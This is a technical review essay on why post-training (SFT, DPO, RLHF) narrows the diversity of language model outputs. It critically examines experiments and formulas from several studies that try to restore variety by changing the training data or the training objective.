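A diversity score that includes wrong answers can hide narrowing among the correct ones. After longer training on code, one of the RL-Zero models solved 67% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from under 2%. The distance between all its answers rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but the distance between its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. This last comparison has the same flaw as before, because the two models solved different problems.

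Lost variety also makes repeated attempts less useful. A common method is to generate 16 answers to a mathematics problem and take the most frequent one. On GSM8K, this raises the base model's score from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 points, largely because Think already scores 93% and has little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that each scored about 49% on algebra. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics gained 15 points from this method. Think with its reasoning switched off had half as much diversity among its correct answers and gained 7 points.

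### Switching off the written reasoning

Think's written reasoning might explain part of the difference between the two versions. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each of Think's replies with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer immediately. Diversity hardly changed on most tasks, and they conclude that removing the reasoning did not restore it on any task. On GSM8K, for example, the mean distance went from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell by 18 points.

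Their figures for summaries don't fit that conclusion. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts that earlier studies also used, the mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, with the base model at 0.279. The summaries also became much worse. A GPT judge preferred 12.5% of them to the reference summary on TL;DR, down from 38.2%, and 49.6% on the news stories, down from 97.8%. No program can check whether a summary is correct, so we can't tell how much of the restored variety was among good summaries.

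Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has finished, but they tested only one inference-time change. They didn't test two methods that had restored some variety in other models: asking for several answers in one reply, as Verbalized Sampling does, and mixing a chat model's predictions with its base model's. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that on most tasks the reasoning format isn't what makes Think's answers alike.

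### How far the comparison implicates the data

The strongest evidence that the data are responsible for collapse comes from Instruct, which unusually started from Think's SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint had already collapsed, but further SFT with the same imitation objective and different examples made the model more varied. On the median task, it regained 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. This wasn't only a return of errors, because the distance between correct answers on the algebra problems rose from 0.051 to 0.110, almost back to the base model's 0.119.

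However, accuracy on those problems also fell, from 76% to 56%. Instruct also started from Think's weights, so the 38% loss is what remained after Think's examples removed diversity and Instruct's examples restored some of it. We don't know how much diversity Instruct's examples would have removed from a fresh base model.

Answer format also affects diversity. Karouzos and colleagues argue that it doesn't confound their comparison, since Think stays narrow without its reasoning. But averaged over all 15 tasks, Instruct's lead over Think after SFT shrinks from 0.070 to 0.043 when Think also answers directly, which leaves about three fifths of the gap. On TL;DR and the CNN and Daily Mail stories, Think is instead more varied than Instruct.

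Even that remainder can't be attributed to the number of teachers. Instruct's examples come from more sources than Think's, but they also leave out the reasoning, and some teach the model to call outside software. Karouzos and colleagues sensibly advise developers to draw examples from several models with different training, but they didn't run an experiment that changed only the number of sources. They write only that collapse "co-varies" with the data.

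The DPO stage raises a similar problem. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small loss there to SFT having left little to remove. But Instruct lost 23 of its remaining 62 points, or 37%, and at that rate Think would have lost 14 of its remaining 38 points instead of 4. They suggest that DPO has a weaker effect on a model that is already narrow, because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway. Much of the preference data came from other models, however, so the answers may not be close. The two versions also trained on different pairs, and nobody swapped the pairs to test whether they caused the difference in losses.

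The Think and Instruct versions both finished with a little over a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data decide when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how far. They think developers would have to change the training objective to raise the final level. The two versions' final figures match for stories (37%) and opinions (22%), but they differ by more than 10 points on eight of the 15 tasks. On GSM8K, for example, Instruct ended with 45% and Think with 30%.

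Think and Instruct could also have reached the same end point because they shared data. Instruct inherited the effects of Think's examples, both drew their DPO prompts from one pool, and both ended with the same RLVR stage. Comparing two models that share only their objectives would be a better test. Karouzos and colleagues propose removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, among other changes. But Think and Instruct had no KL penalty in their RLVR stages either, so its absence can't explain why RL-Zero stayed varied.

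### Fine-tuning on a real spread of answers

Skobelev and colleagues changed the data by fine-tuning four small chat models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Many people in each group had answered the same question, so the training examples contained the group's actual spread of opinion.

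In their collision ratio, they used the people in each group as the target, so a ratio of 1 means human-level diversity. The table gives the median ratio over thousands of question-group pairs, with the range across the three surveys.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 |
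| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

About 3,000 examples were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level. A model could match the amount of variety but still get the opinions wrong, for instance by answering 30/70 where people split 70/30, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. The median distance fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11. The ratios also stayed between 1.01 and 1.05 when they compared the models with respondents left out of the training data.

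Skobelev and colleagues' other experiment used people's accepted solutions to programming problems. Whole programs almost never match exactly, so they measured how many edits it takes to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1. SFT therefore reduced variety in the two models that started out more varied than the examples and increased it in the other two.

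With too few examples, fine-tuning made matters worse. The smaller Qwen model began at the human level on the American General Social Survey, rose to a ratio of 2.22 after a little training, and came back to 0.99 only with more data. Skobelev and colleagues explain how this can happen by imagining the same training run many times, each time on a fresh sample:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\,\text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\,\Big].$$

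Here $R$ is the ratio, $p$ is the true distribution of answers and $C(p)$ is its collision probability. The variance measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from run to run, and $b$ is the error that remains after averaging over the runs. The first two terms in the brackets can't be negative, so they push towards collapse. The third can be positive or negative, so it can push towards collapse or away from it.

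If people split 50/50 on a question, one small sample might train a model to answer 70/30 and another might train it to answer 30/70. The errors cancel on average, so $b$ is zero, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two people's answers, a ratio of 1.16. The opposite can happen when people split 90/10 and a model that started from an even split has only reached 70/30. Two of its answers match 58% of the time, compared with 82% for two people's answers, so the model is too varied, with a ratio of 0.71.

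These experiments show that SFT has no built-in tendency to collapse when the examples are plentiful and varied. They don't show what had narrowed the four chat models, since fine-tuning on human answers would correct the imbalance whatever its cause. This fine-tuning also requires many human answers to the same or very similar prompts. Surveys and programming contests produce these naturally, but a developer would struggle to collect them for every request a user might make.

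### Preference pairs without human raters

The Olmo 3 results also bear on the claim that human taste drives the collapse. Karouzos and colleagues report that Think's roughly 200,000 preference pairs came from Delta Learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected. Instruct's pairs used the same pool of prompts, with some added pairs that a GPT model had judged. DPO on these pairs still reduced Instruct's diversity by 23 points on average, and by 63 points on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does.

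A preference stage can reduce diversity even when no people rate the answers. Human taste may still have had an indirect influence, because the models that wrote and judged the answers had probably learned from human preferences. Pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's also teaches the trained model to write more like the stronger one, so if the stronger model's answers are uniform, DPO can make the trained model's answers more uniform too.

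An experiment at Meta removed even this indirect influence from the choice of winners. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. The model called more than 10% of these people Astrid. For ordinary DPO, a program picked the pairs by format alone, so a valid reply won and an invalid one lost, whatever the name.

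Lanchantin and colleagues then sampled 10,000 replies from each model. They counted the distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid replies and averaged the three shares. In the "online" versions, the model wrote new answers for the pairs during training.

| Model | Distinct values | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 46% |
| Ordinary DPO | 20.4% | 99% |
| Ordinary DPO, online | 8.5% | 100% |
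| Diverse Preference Optimization | 45.0% | 99% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, online | 54.1% | 100% |

The first drop, from 24.1% to 20.4%, probably reflects a larger sample rather than a loss of diversity. The trained model gave twice as many valid replies, and larger samples contain more repeats. The number of distinct values per attribute rose from about 1,100 to about 2,000. The online result is a real collapse, with only about 850 distinct values per attribute in twice as many valid replies.

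All valid people had scored the same, so the ideal solution would have kept their original proportions. Typicality bias can't explain the collapse, because the program that chose the winners didn't favor any name. The collapse looks more like the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which a model reinforces whatever it already produces most often.

### Letting rare good answers win

The last two rows of the table come from a change in the data. When developers build DPO pairs from a pool of answers, they usually pick the answer a reward model scores highest as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss, with $\beta$ at 0.1, but changed how the pairs were chosen. They picked the most unusual answer from a high-scoring group as the winner and the most common answer from a low-scoring group as the loser.

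A setting called $\rho$ controls how wide the groups are. At 0%, the method picks the same pair as ordinary DPO, and at 50%, every answer belongs to one group or the other. Lanchantin and colleagues tried judging how unusual an answer was by the model's own probabilities, by word frequency, and by asking a larger language model. In the test with invented people, all valid replies had the same score, so the researchers marked the rarest valid reply as preferred over the most common one. They also kept some pairs of valid and invalid replies to protect quality.

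With the same loss, online training on the new pairs produced 54.1% distinct values, compared with 8.5% for ordinary pairs. That is more than a sixfold increase, although the abstract of *Diverse Preference Optimization* describes it as "45.6% more diverse", using the difference in percentage points. A separate reward model rated the replies about as highly as before.

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, pairs like these make $\alpha$ negative because they favour text to which the model assigns low probability. The exponent $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ then drops below 1 and flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. With $\alpha = -0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and three equally good jokes that started at 50/30/20 end at about 42/32/26. The real method is a little more complicated because it compares extremes from a pool, but it also flattens the distribution.

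In the second task, which was closer to creative writing, the model was given a title and had to list five words that a story might use. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 5,000 titles, with a pool of 100 answers for each, and tested on 1,000 others. At $\rho = 30\%$, their model used 74.6% more distinct words than one trained with ordinary DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from ordinary DPO contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. Their model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score. They also varied $\beta$ and the temperature for the ordinary DPO models, and their method was at least as diverse at any given level of quality.

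The advantage was smaller for complete stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave each list of words to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from it. Again at $\rho = 30\%$, the paragraphs used 15% more distinct words than those based on lists from ordinary DPO, and 6% more than those based on lists from the original model. Counting distinct words is also a poor way to tell whether stories differ, because a chatbot that told one joke in 16 wordings could use many distinct words.

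This comes closer than the Olmo 3 comparison to a controlled test, because the starting model and the loss were the same and only the pairs differed. It rules out the idea that DPO must narrow a model whatever the data. It is less useful for explaining why ordinary chatbots collapse, because favouring rare answers would counteract a narrowing tendency in the objective just as well as one in the data. The new pairs also encode a preference for variety, which ordinary ratings don't, because whether an answer is rare depends on the rest of the pool. A reward for single answers can't represent that preference, so one could fairly describe the method as a new objective implemented through the data.

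### Answers that never reach a rater

Preference data can teach a model to keep an answer only if that answer appears among the candidates. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, Song (2026) notes more generally that preference training works only on sampled responses, so the way developers generate candidates limits which behaviours a model can learn.

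The limit is severe when the candidates come from a model that has already collapsed. If a chatbot tells one joke 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, about 4% of randomly drawn pairs include the second joke. In the other 96%, a rater who would have preferred the second joke cannot choose it. A pool of 100 answers has an 87% chance of containing the second joke, which is one reason Lanchantin and colleagues' large pools are useful.

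More varied raters can't solve this problem alone, because they would still be choosing between nearly identical answers. The Community Alignment dataset (2025) was designed to vary both the candidate answers and the people who judge them. More varied answers would let a minority preference show up in the data, but the trained model might still not reflect it, because RLHF with a small $\beta$ magnifies the majority's lead.

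## What happens when the objective changes and the data stay the same?

Lanchantin and colleagues restored variety by choosing different preference pairs for an unchanged DPO loss. Other researchers have changed the loss while keeping the same pairs or example answers. If the objective causes mode collapse, changing it should bring variety back. Variety fell when Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$, but that changed only the strength of the KL penalty. Later experiments changed the form of the penalty, the loss used in SFT, or the reward itself.

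### Other penalties on the same preference pairs

The KL penalty belongs to a family of measures, the f-divergences, that depend on the ratio $u = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is how much more likely an answer has become since preference training began. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out how to run DPO with other members of the family. In the ideal solution, an answer's reward equals $\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the loss for a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$ is

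$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary DPO, which has a reverse KL penalty, uses $f'(u) = \log u$. Forward KL uses $-1/u$, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, uses $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$. The experiment therefore replaces one function and leaves the pairs alone.

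The replacement matters because $\log u$ has no upper limit, whereas $-1/u$ never rises above zero. With forward KL, making a preferred answer even more likely soon brings almost no further gain. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model gives the preferred answer 98% of the time under reverse KL and 89% under forward KL.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open base model, on Anthropic's HH dataset and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU in the table measures how much the wording of the responses overlaps, so a lower score means more varied wording. Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs in which the trained model ranks the preferred answer first.

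| Penalty | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Share of distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.19% | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Halfway between reverse and forward KL | 61.72% | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL produced 39% more distinct sequences than ordinary DPO, but the model learned very little about which answers people prefer. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a margin of error of about 6 points. If so, the forward KL model could have been guessing. The Jensen-Shannon model got one fewer pair right than ordinary DPO and produced 5% more distinct sequences, so the gain in diversity at roughly equal quality was tiny.

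Forward KL may have kept variety by preventing the model from learning much from its preference pairs, since a model that learns little stays close to where it started. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include the starting model's own diversity. The measures also cover only wording. These results fit well with GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength.

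Wang and colleagues found the same order in a simpler test, in which GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. But a penalty that should in theory preserve variety may still be hard to use. When they subtracted the alternative penalties from the reward in PPO, training became unstable because their values varied so widely.

### Separate weights for variety and for the reference model

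Slocum and colleagues changed the penalty in a way that addresses the cause they propose. In RLHF, the penalty's two parts, the entropy term and the term for staying close to the reference model, share the weight $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term a weight of its own, written here as $\tau$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \tau H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)].$$

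Setting $\tau = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so $r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \tau\log\pi(y)$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\tau\big).$$

The weight $\tau$ alone now controls how much the model magnifies differences in reward. At $\tau = 1$, the model doesn't exaggerate the raters' preferences, even when $\beta$ is small. Ordinary RLHF can achieve this only by raising $\beta$ to 1, and it still weights each response by its full probability under the reference model.

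The two methods give different results when the reference model favours one answer. In the earlier example, where raters prefer answer $A$ by 60 to 40 and the reference model favours it by 99 to 1, ordinary RLHF at $\beta = 1$ gives $A$ 99.3% of the time. Soft Preference Learning with $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ shrinks the reference odds from 99 to $99^{0.1}$, or about 1.6, and gives $A$ 70% of the time. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, both methods would give $A$ 60% of the time.

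Unfortunately, the same exponent also makes garbled answers more likely relative to sensible ones. If the reference model makes a sensible answer a million times as likely as a garbled one, an exponent of 0.1 reduces that ratio to about four, and there are far more ways to garble an answer than to write it well. The reward model may not help much, since raters seldom see gibberish. Slocum and colleagues found that quality falls as $\tau$ rises, and that the best results lay between ordinary DPO and fully preserving the raters' split.

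The method also has a DPO version, which trains on the same pairs as before. Its ideal solution is ordinary DPO's ideal solution with every probability raised to the power $\beta/\tau$ and rescaled. This is the same as applying a temperature of $\tau/\beta$ to whole answers, which flattens the distribution without changing how the answers rank by probability.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH pairs, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and $\tau/\beta$ set to eight values from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted diversity against quality to compare methods at equal quality. Using three measures of each gave nine plots. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO sampled at higher token temperatures on all nine. It also did better on six when DPO used improved sampling rules, such as min-p, which discards any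 token much less likely than the top one.

On the other three plots, changing how an ordinary DPO model samples worked about as well as changing its objective. The experiment also lacks an important control, which is ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$. Every run used $\beta = 0.1$, so we can't tell whether raising it would have achieved the same trade-off. Theory predicts that it would when the reference model is neutral.

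A second experiment used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. The base model was another version of Mistral-7B, trained on the UltraFeedback pairs. The table compares ordinary DPO with Soft Preference Learning (SPL) at $\tau/\beta = 1.1$.

| Problems | DPO, one attempt | SPL, one attempt | DPO, best of 128 | SPL, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
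| GSM8K, medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| MATH, easy | 22.5% | 18.0% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| MATH, medium | 5.4% | 3.4% | 69.1% | 62.0% |
| MATH, hard | 0.9% | 0.8% | 28.0% | 29.2% |

The added variety helped on hard problems, where the approach a model uses most often usually fails, but only when the model had many attempts. It lowered the chance of a correct first answer at every difficulty level. The ten-point gain on hard GSM8K problems also depends on the settings. Raising ordinary DPO's temperature to 1.1 produced more than half of that gain, and Soft Preference Learning at $\tau/\beta = 1.2$ scored 43.1%, below ordinary DPO. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

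Multiple-choice questions gave a cleaner result. The method should preserve a model's ranking of the options, so it should make the model less confident without changing its answers. On two standard tests, ordinary DPO left the model more overconfident than its SFT starting point. Raising $\tau$ reduced the overconfidence, eventually to below the starting level, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the entropy weight controls how sharply a model concentrates its probability, but questions with one right answer can't show mode collapse itself.

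### Does the SFT loss add narrowing of its own?

SFT allows a similar test, because a researcher can keep the example answers and replace cross-entropy with another loss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called GEM in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They accept that cross-entropy teaches a model the distribution of its examples when there are many. But they argue that most prompts in an SFT dataset have very few answers, often only one, and that a model matching a single answer perfectly will give it every time.

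Each step of cross-entropy training raises the score of the example's next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that after "I like", a model gives "tea" a probability of 40%, "jazz" 30%, "coffee" 20% and "rain" 10%, and the next word in the example is "coffee". Cross-entropy lowers the scores of "tea", "jazz" and "rain" in the proportions 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, although all three words make sense. GEM lowers the scores of the likeliest alternatives more than cross-entropy does, and the scores of rare ones less. At the setting Li and colleagues used, the proportions are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06.

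GEM also has a different target distribution. With ample data, its optimum is $p(y)^{\kappa}$, rescaled to sum to 1, where $p$ is the distribution of the examples and $\kappa$ was 0.7 in the main experiments. If the examples split 80/20 between two continuations, the target is 80/20 under cross-entropy and about 72.5/27.5 under GEM. GEM would therefore produce more variety than cross-entropy even if cross-entropy reproduced the examples perfectly, so we can't conclude from GEM's success alone that cross-entropy adds any narrowing.

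The experiment trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with three passes through about 61,000 examples written by GPT-4 and other chatbots. A reward model estimated how often the trained models' chat answers would beat GPT-4's.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval programs, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
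| HumanEval programs, at least one correct in 100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Mean embedding distance between answers | 0.139 | 0.154 |

The GEM model's single answers were equally good, and it solved more of the programming problems when it had many attempts. Of the loss changes discussed so far, this one has the clearest gain at equal quality.

But part of the gain may only reflect a higher effective temperature. Li and colleagues sampled the chat answers and programs from both models at temperature 0.6. In the ideal case, a GEM model at 0.6 behaves like a cross-entropy model at $0.6/0.7$, or about 0.86, so a fair comparison would include the cross-entropy model at that temperature. Li and colleagues argue that raising the temperature gives too much probability to nonsensical tokens. This is a real danger well above 1, but less of one at 0.86.

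Temperature is probably not the whole explanation, because the GEM model also retained more of what it had learned in pretraining. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, cross-entropy lowered the average score by 1.5 points and GEM lowered it by 0.3. Changing the temperature can't restore knowledge that a model has lost. This suggests that repeated passes over a limited dataset with cross-entropy moved the model further from its starting point than necessary.

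Cross-entropy removed very little variety in this experiment. The base model had a mean embedding distance of 0.142 when prompted with five worked examples, and SFT lowered it by 2%, to 0.139. The worked examples may have narrowed the base model's answers, which would hide some of the drop in diversity. But Tulu 3 lost about half of its diversity on poems at SFT, also with cross-entropy, so the loss function alone can't determine how far diversity falls. The training examples, the task and the prompts used for measurement must matter too.

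Simply adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy made words and fragments from unrelated languages appear in otherwise normal sentences. Li and colleagues trace this to tokens that have almost no probability in either the data or the model, for which the push from the bonus can overwhelm that from cross-entropy. Changing the objective can easily make a model's answers more varied, but it is harder to limit the variety to good answers.

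### Rewarding answers for being different

Some researchers directly reward models for giving different answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Darling, in which the model writes eight answers to a prompt and a classifier judges which of them mean the same thing. Darling multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other seven that differ from it. If six of eight jokes use the same pun and the other two are unique, each copy of the pun keeps two sevenths of its quality score and each unique joke keeps all of it.

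They compared Darling with the standard GRPO algorithm, using the same 10,000 user prompts and the same reward model for quality. The table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
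| After GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| After Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, before training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| After GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| After Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Darling improved quality and diversity together. With Diverse Preference Optimization, which changes the preference pairs, the 8B model gave 4.34 distinct answers and had a win rate of 43.5%. But that method uses DPO and Darling uses online reinforcement learning, so the difference in their results doesn't show that changing the objective works better than changing the data.

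NoveltyBench somewhat overstates Darling's diversity, because Darling's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one the benchmark uses to count distinct answers. Those labels are also extra data, so only the quality preferences stayed fixed. Darling also dropped the rescaling of rewards within each group, which the GRPO baseline kept.

A more serious weakness is that Darling adds a new goal without removing whatever narrowed the model, so the result is poor evidence about the cause. The 70B model was already narrow after Meta's post-training, and Darling made it more varied. It would have done so whether Meta's raters, example answers or training objective had narrowed the model. The fall under GRPO from 5.28 to 2.08 distinct answers is better evidence because it shows what happens without the new goal, but biases in the reward model could also have caused it.

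*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a related method called MoDA, tested mainly on Qwen3-8B. The model answers each training prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3." An answer earns a diversity reward only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. The reward is the answer's embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, so one unusual answer can't make the rest look diverse.

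The researchers also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. When they rewarded only quality, the model's answers under the different roles were less varied than the untrained model's answers with the same role instructions, so maximising the quality score reduced variety even though the six prompts differed. When they rewarded only difference, variety was highest, but the model became nearly useless once it received a role. The full method produced 77% more embedding distance than role instructions alone and did better on general tests than either reduced version.

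Diversity gains at equal quality were less consistent than the averages suggest. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a task of proposing new scientific contributions, the Qwen model without written reasoning improved only slightly in diversity, from 0.155 to 0.176, and its quality fell a little.

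*Forty Shades of Blue* tests MoDA by comparing answers to prompts with different role numbers, whereas mode collapse concerns repeated answers to one prompt. A user who leaves out the role is supposed to get the model's standard behaviour. MoDA therefore makes other answers easier to get on request, much as Verbalized Sampling does, but doesn't aim to make the default answer less repetitive.

### What a successful change of objective can prove

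These experiments show that the objective can control how concentrated a model's answers are. They can't rule out bias in the preference data, because an objective that responds less to reward also reduces the effect of any such bias.

Soft Preference Learning makes this easy to see. Suppose raters have a typicality bias of strength $\alpha$, so the reward contains $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ in addition to the true quality. The ideal solution is then

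$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{(\alpha+\beta)/\tau}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\tau\big).$$

In the earlier example of three equally good jokes that start at 50/30/20, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary RLHF produces about 92/7/1. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 makes the exponent 1 and restores 50/30/20, although the raters are as biased as before. Removing their bias would restore the same split, so we can't identify the cause from either result alone.

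The two remedies differ in their effect on quality. Raising $\tau$, like raising $\beta$, also weakens rewards for answers that really are better, whereas removing the raters' bias does not. If changing the data restores as much variety as changing the objective, but without the same loss of quality, that suggests the data were biased.

This comparison needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the bias toward familiar text, because a judge or reward model with that bias will count some of the restored variety as a loss of quality. The programming and mathematics results are more trustworthy than the chat scores because a program can check the answers, but it can't check jokes and stories in the same way.

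The formula also suggests a way to measure the bias, $\alpha$. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's log odds should be $(\alpha+\beta)/\tau$ times the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, that factor is 0.5 if raters are unbiased and 2.5 if $\alpha$ is 0.4. Slocum and colleagues already trained models with eight values of $\tau$ on the same pairs, but measured overall diversity rather than the odds of equally good answers. If the estimates of $\alpha$ agreed across all eight values, they would be evidence about the raters. If they didn't, training had probably failed to reach the ideal solution.
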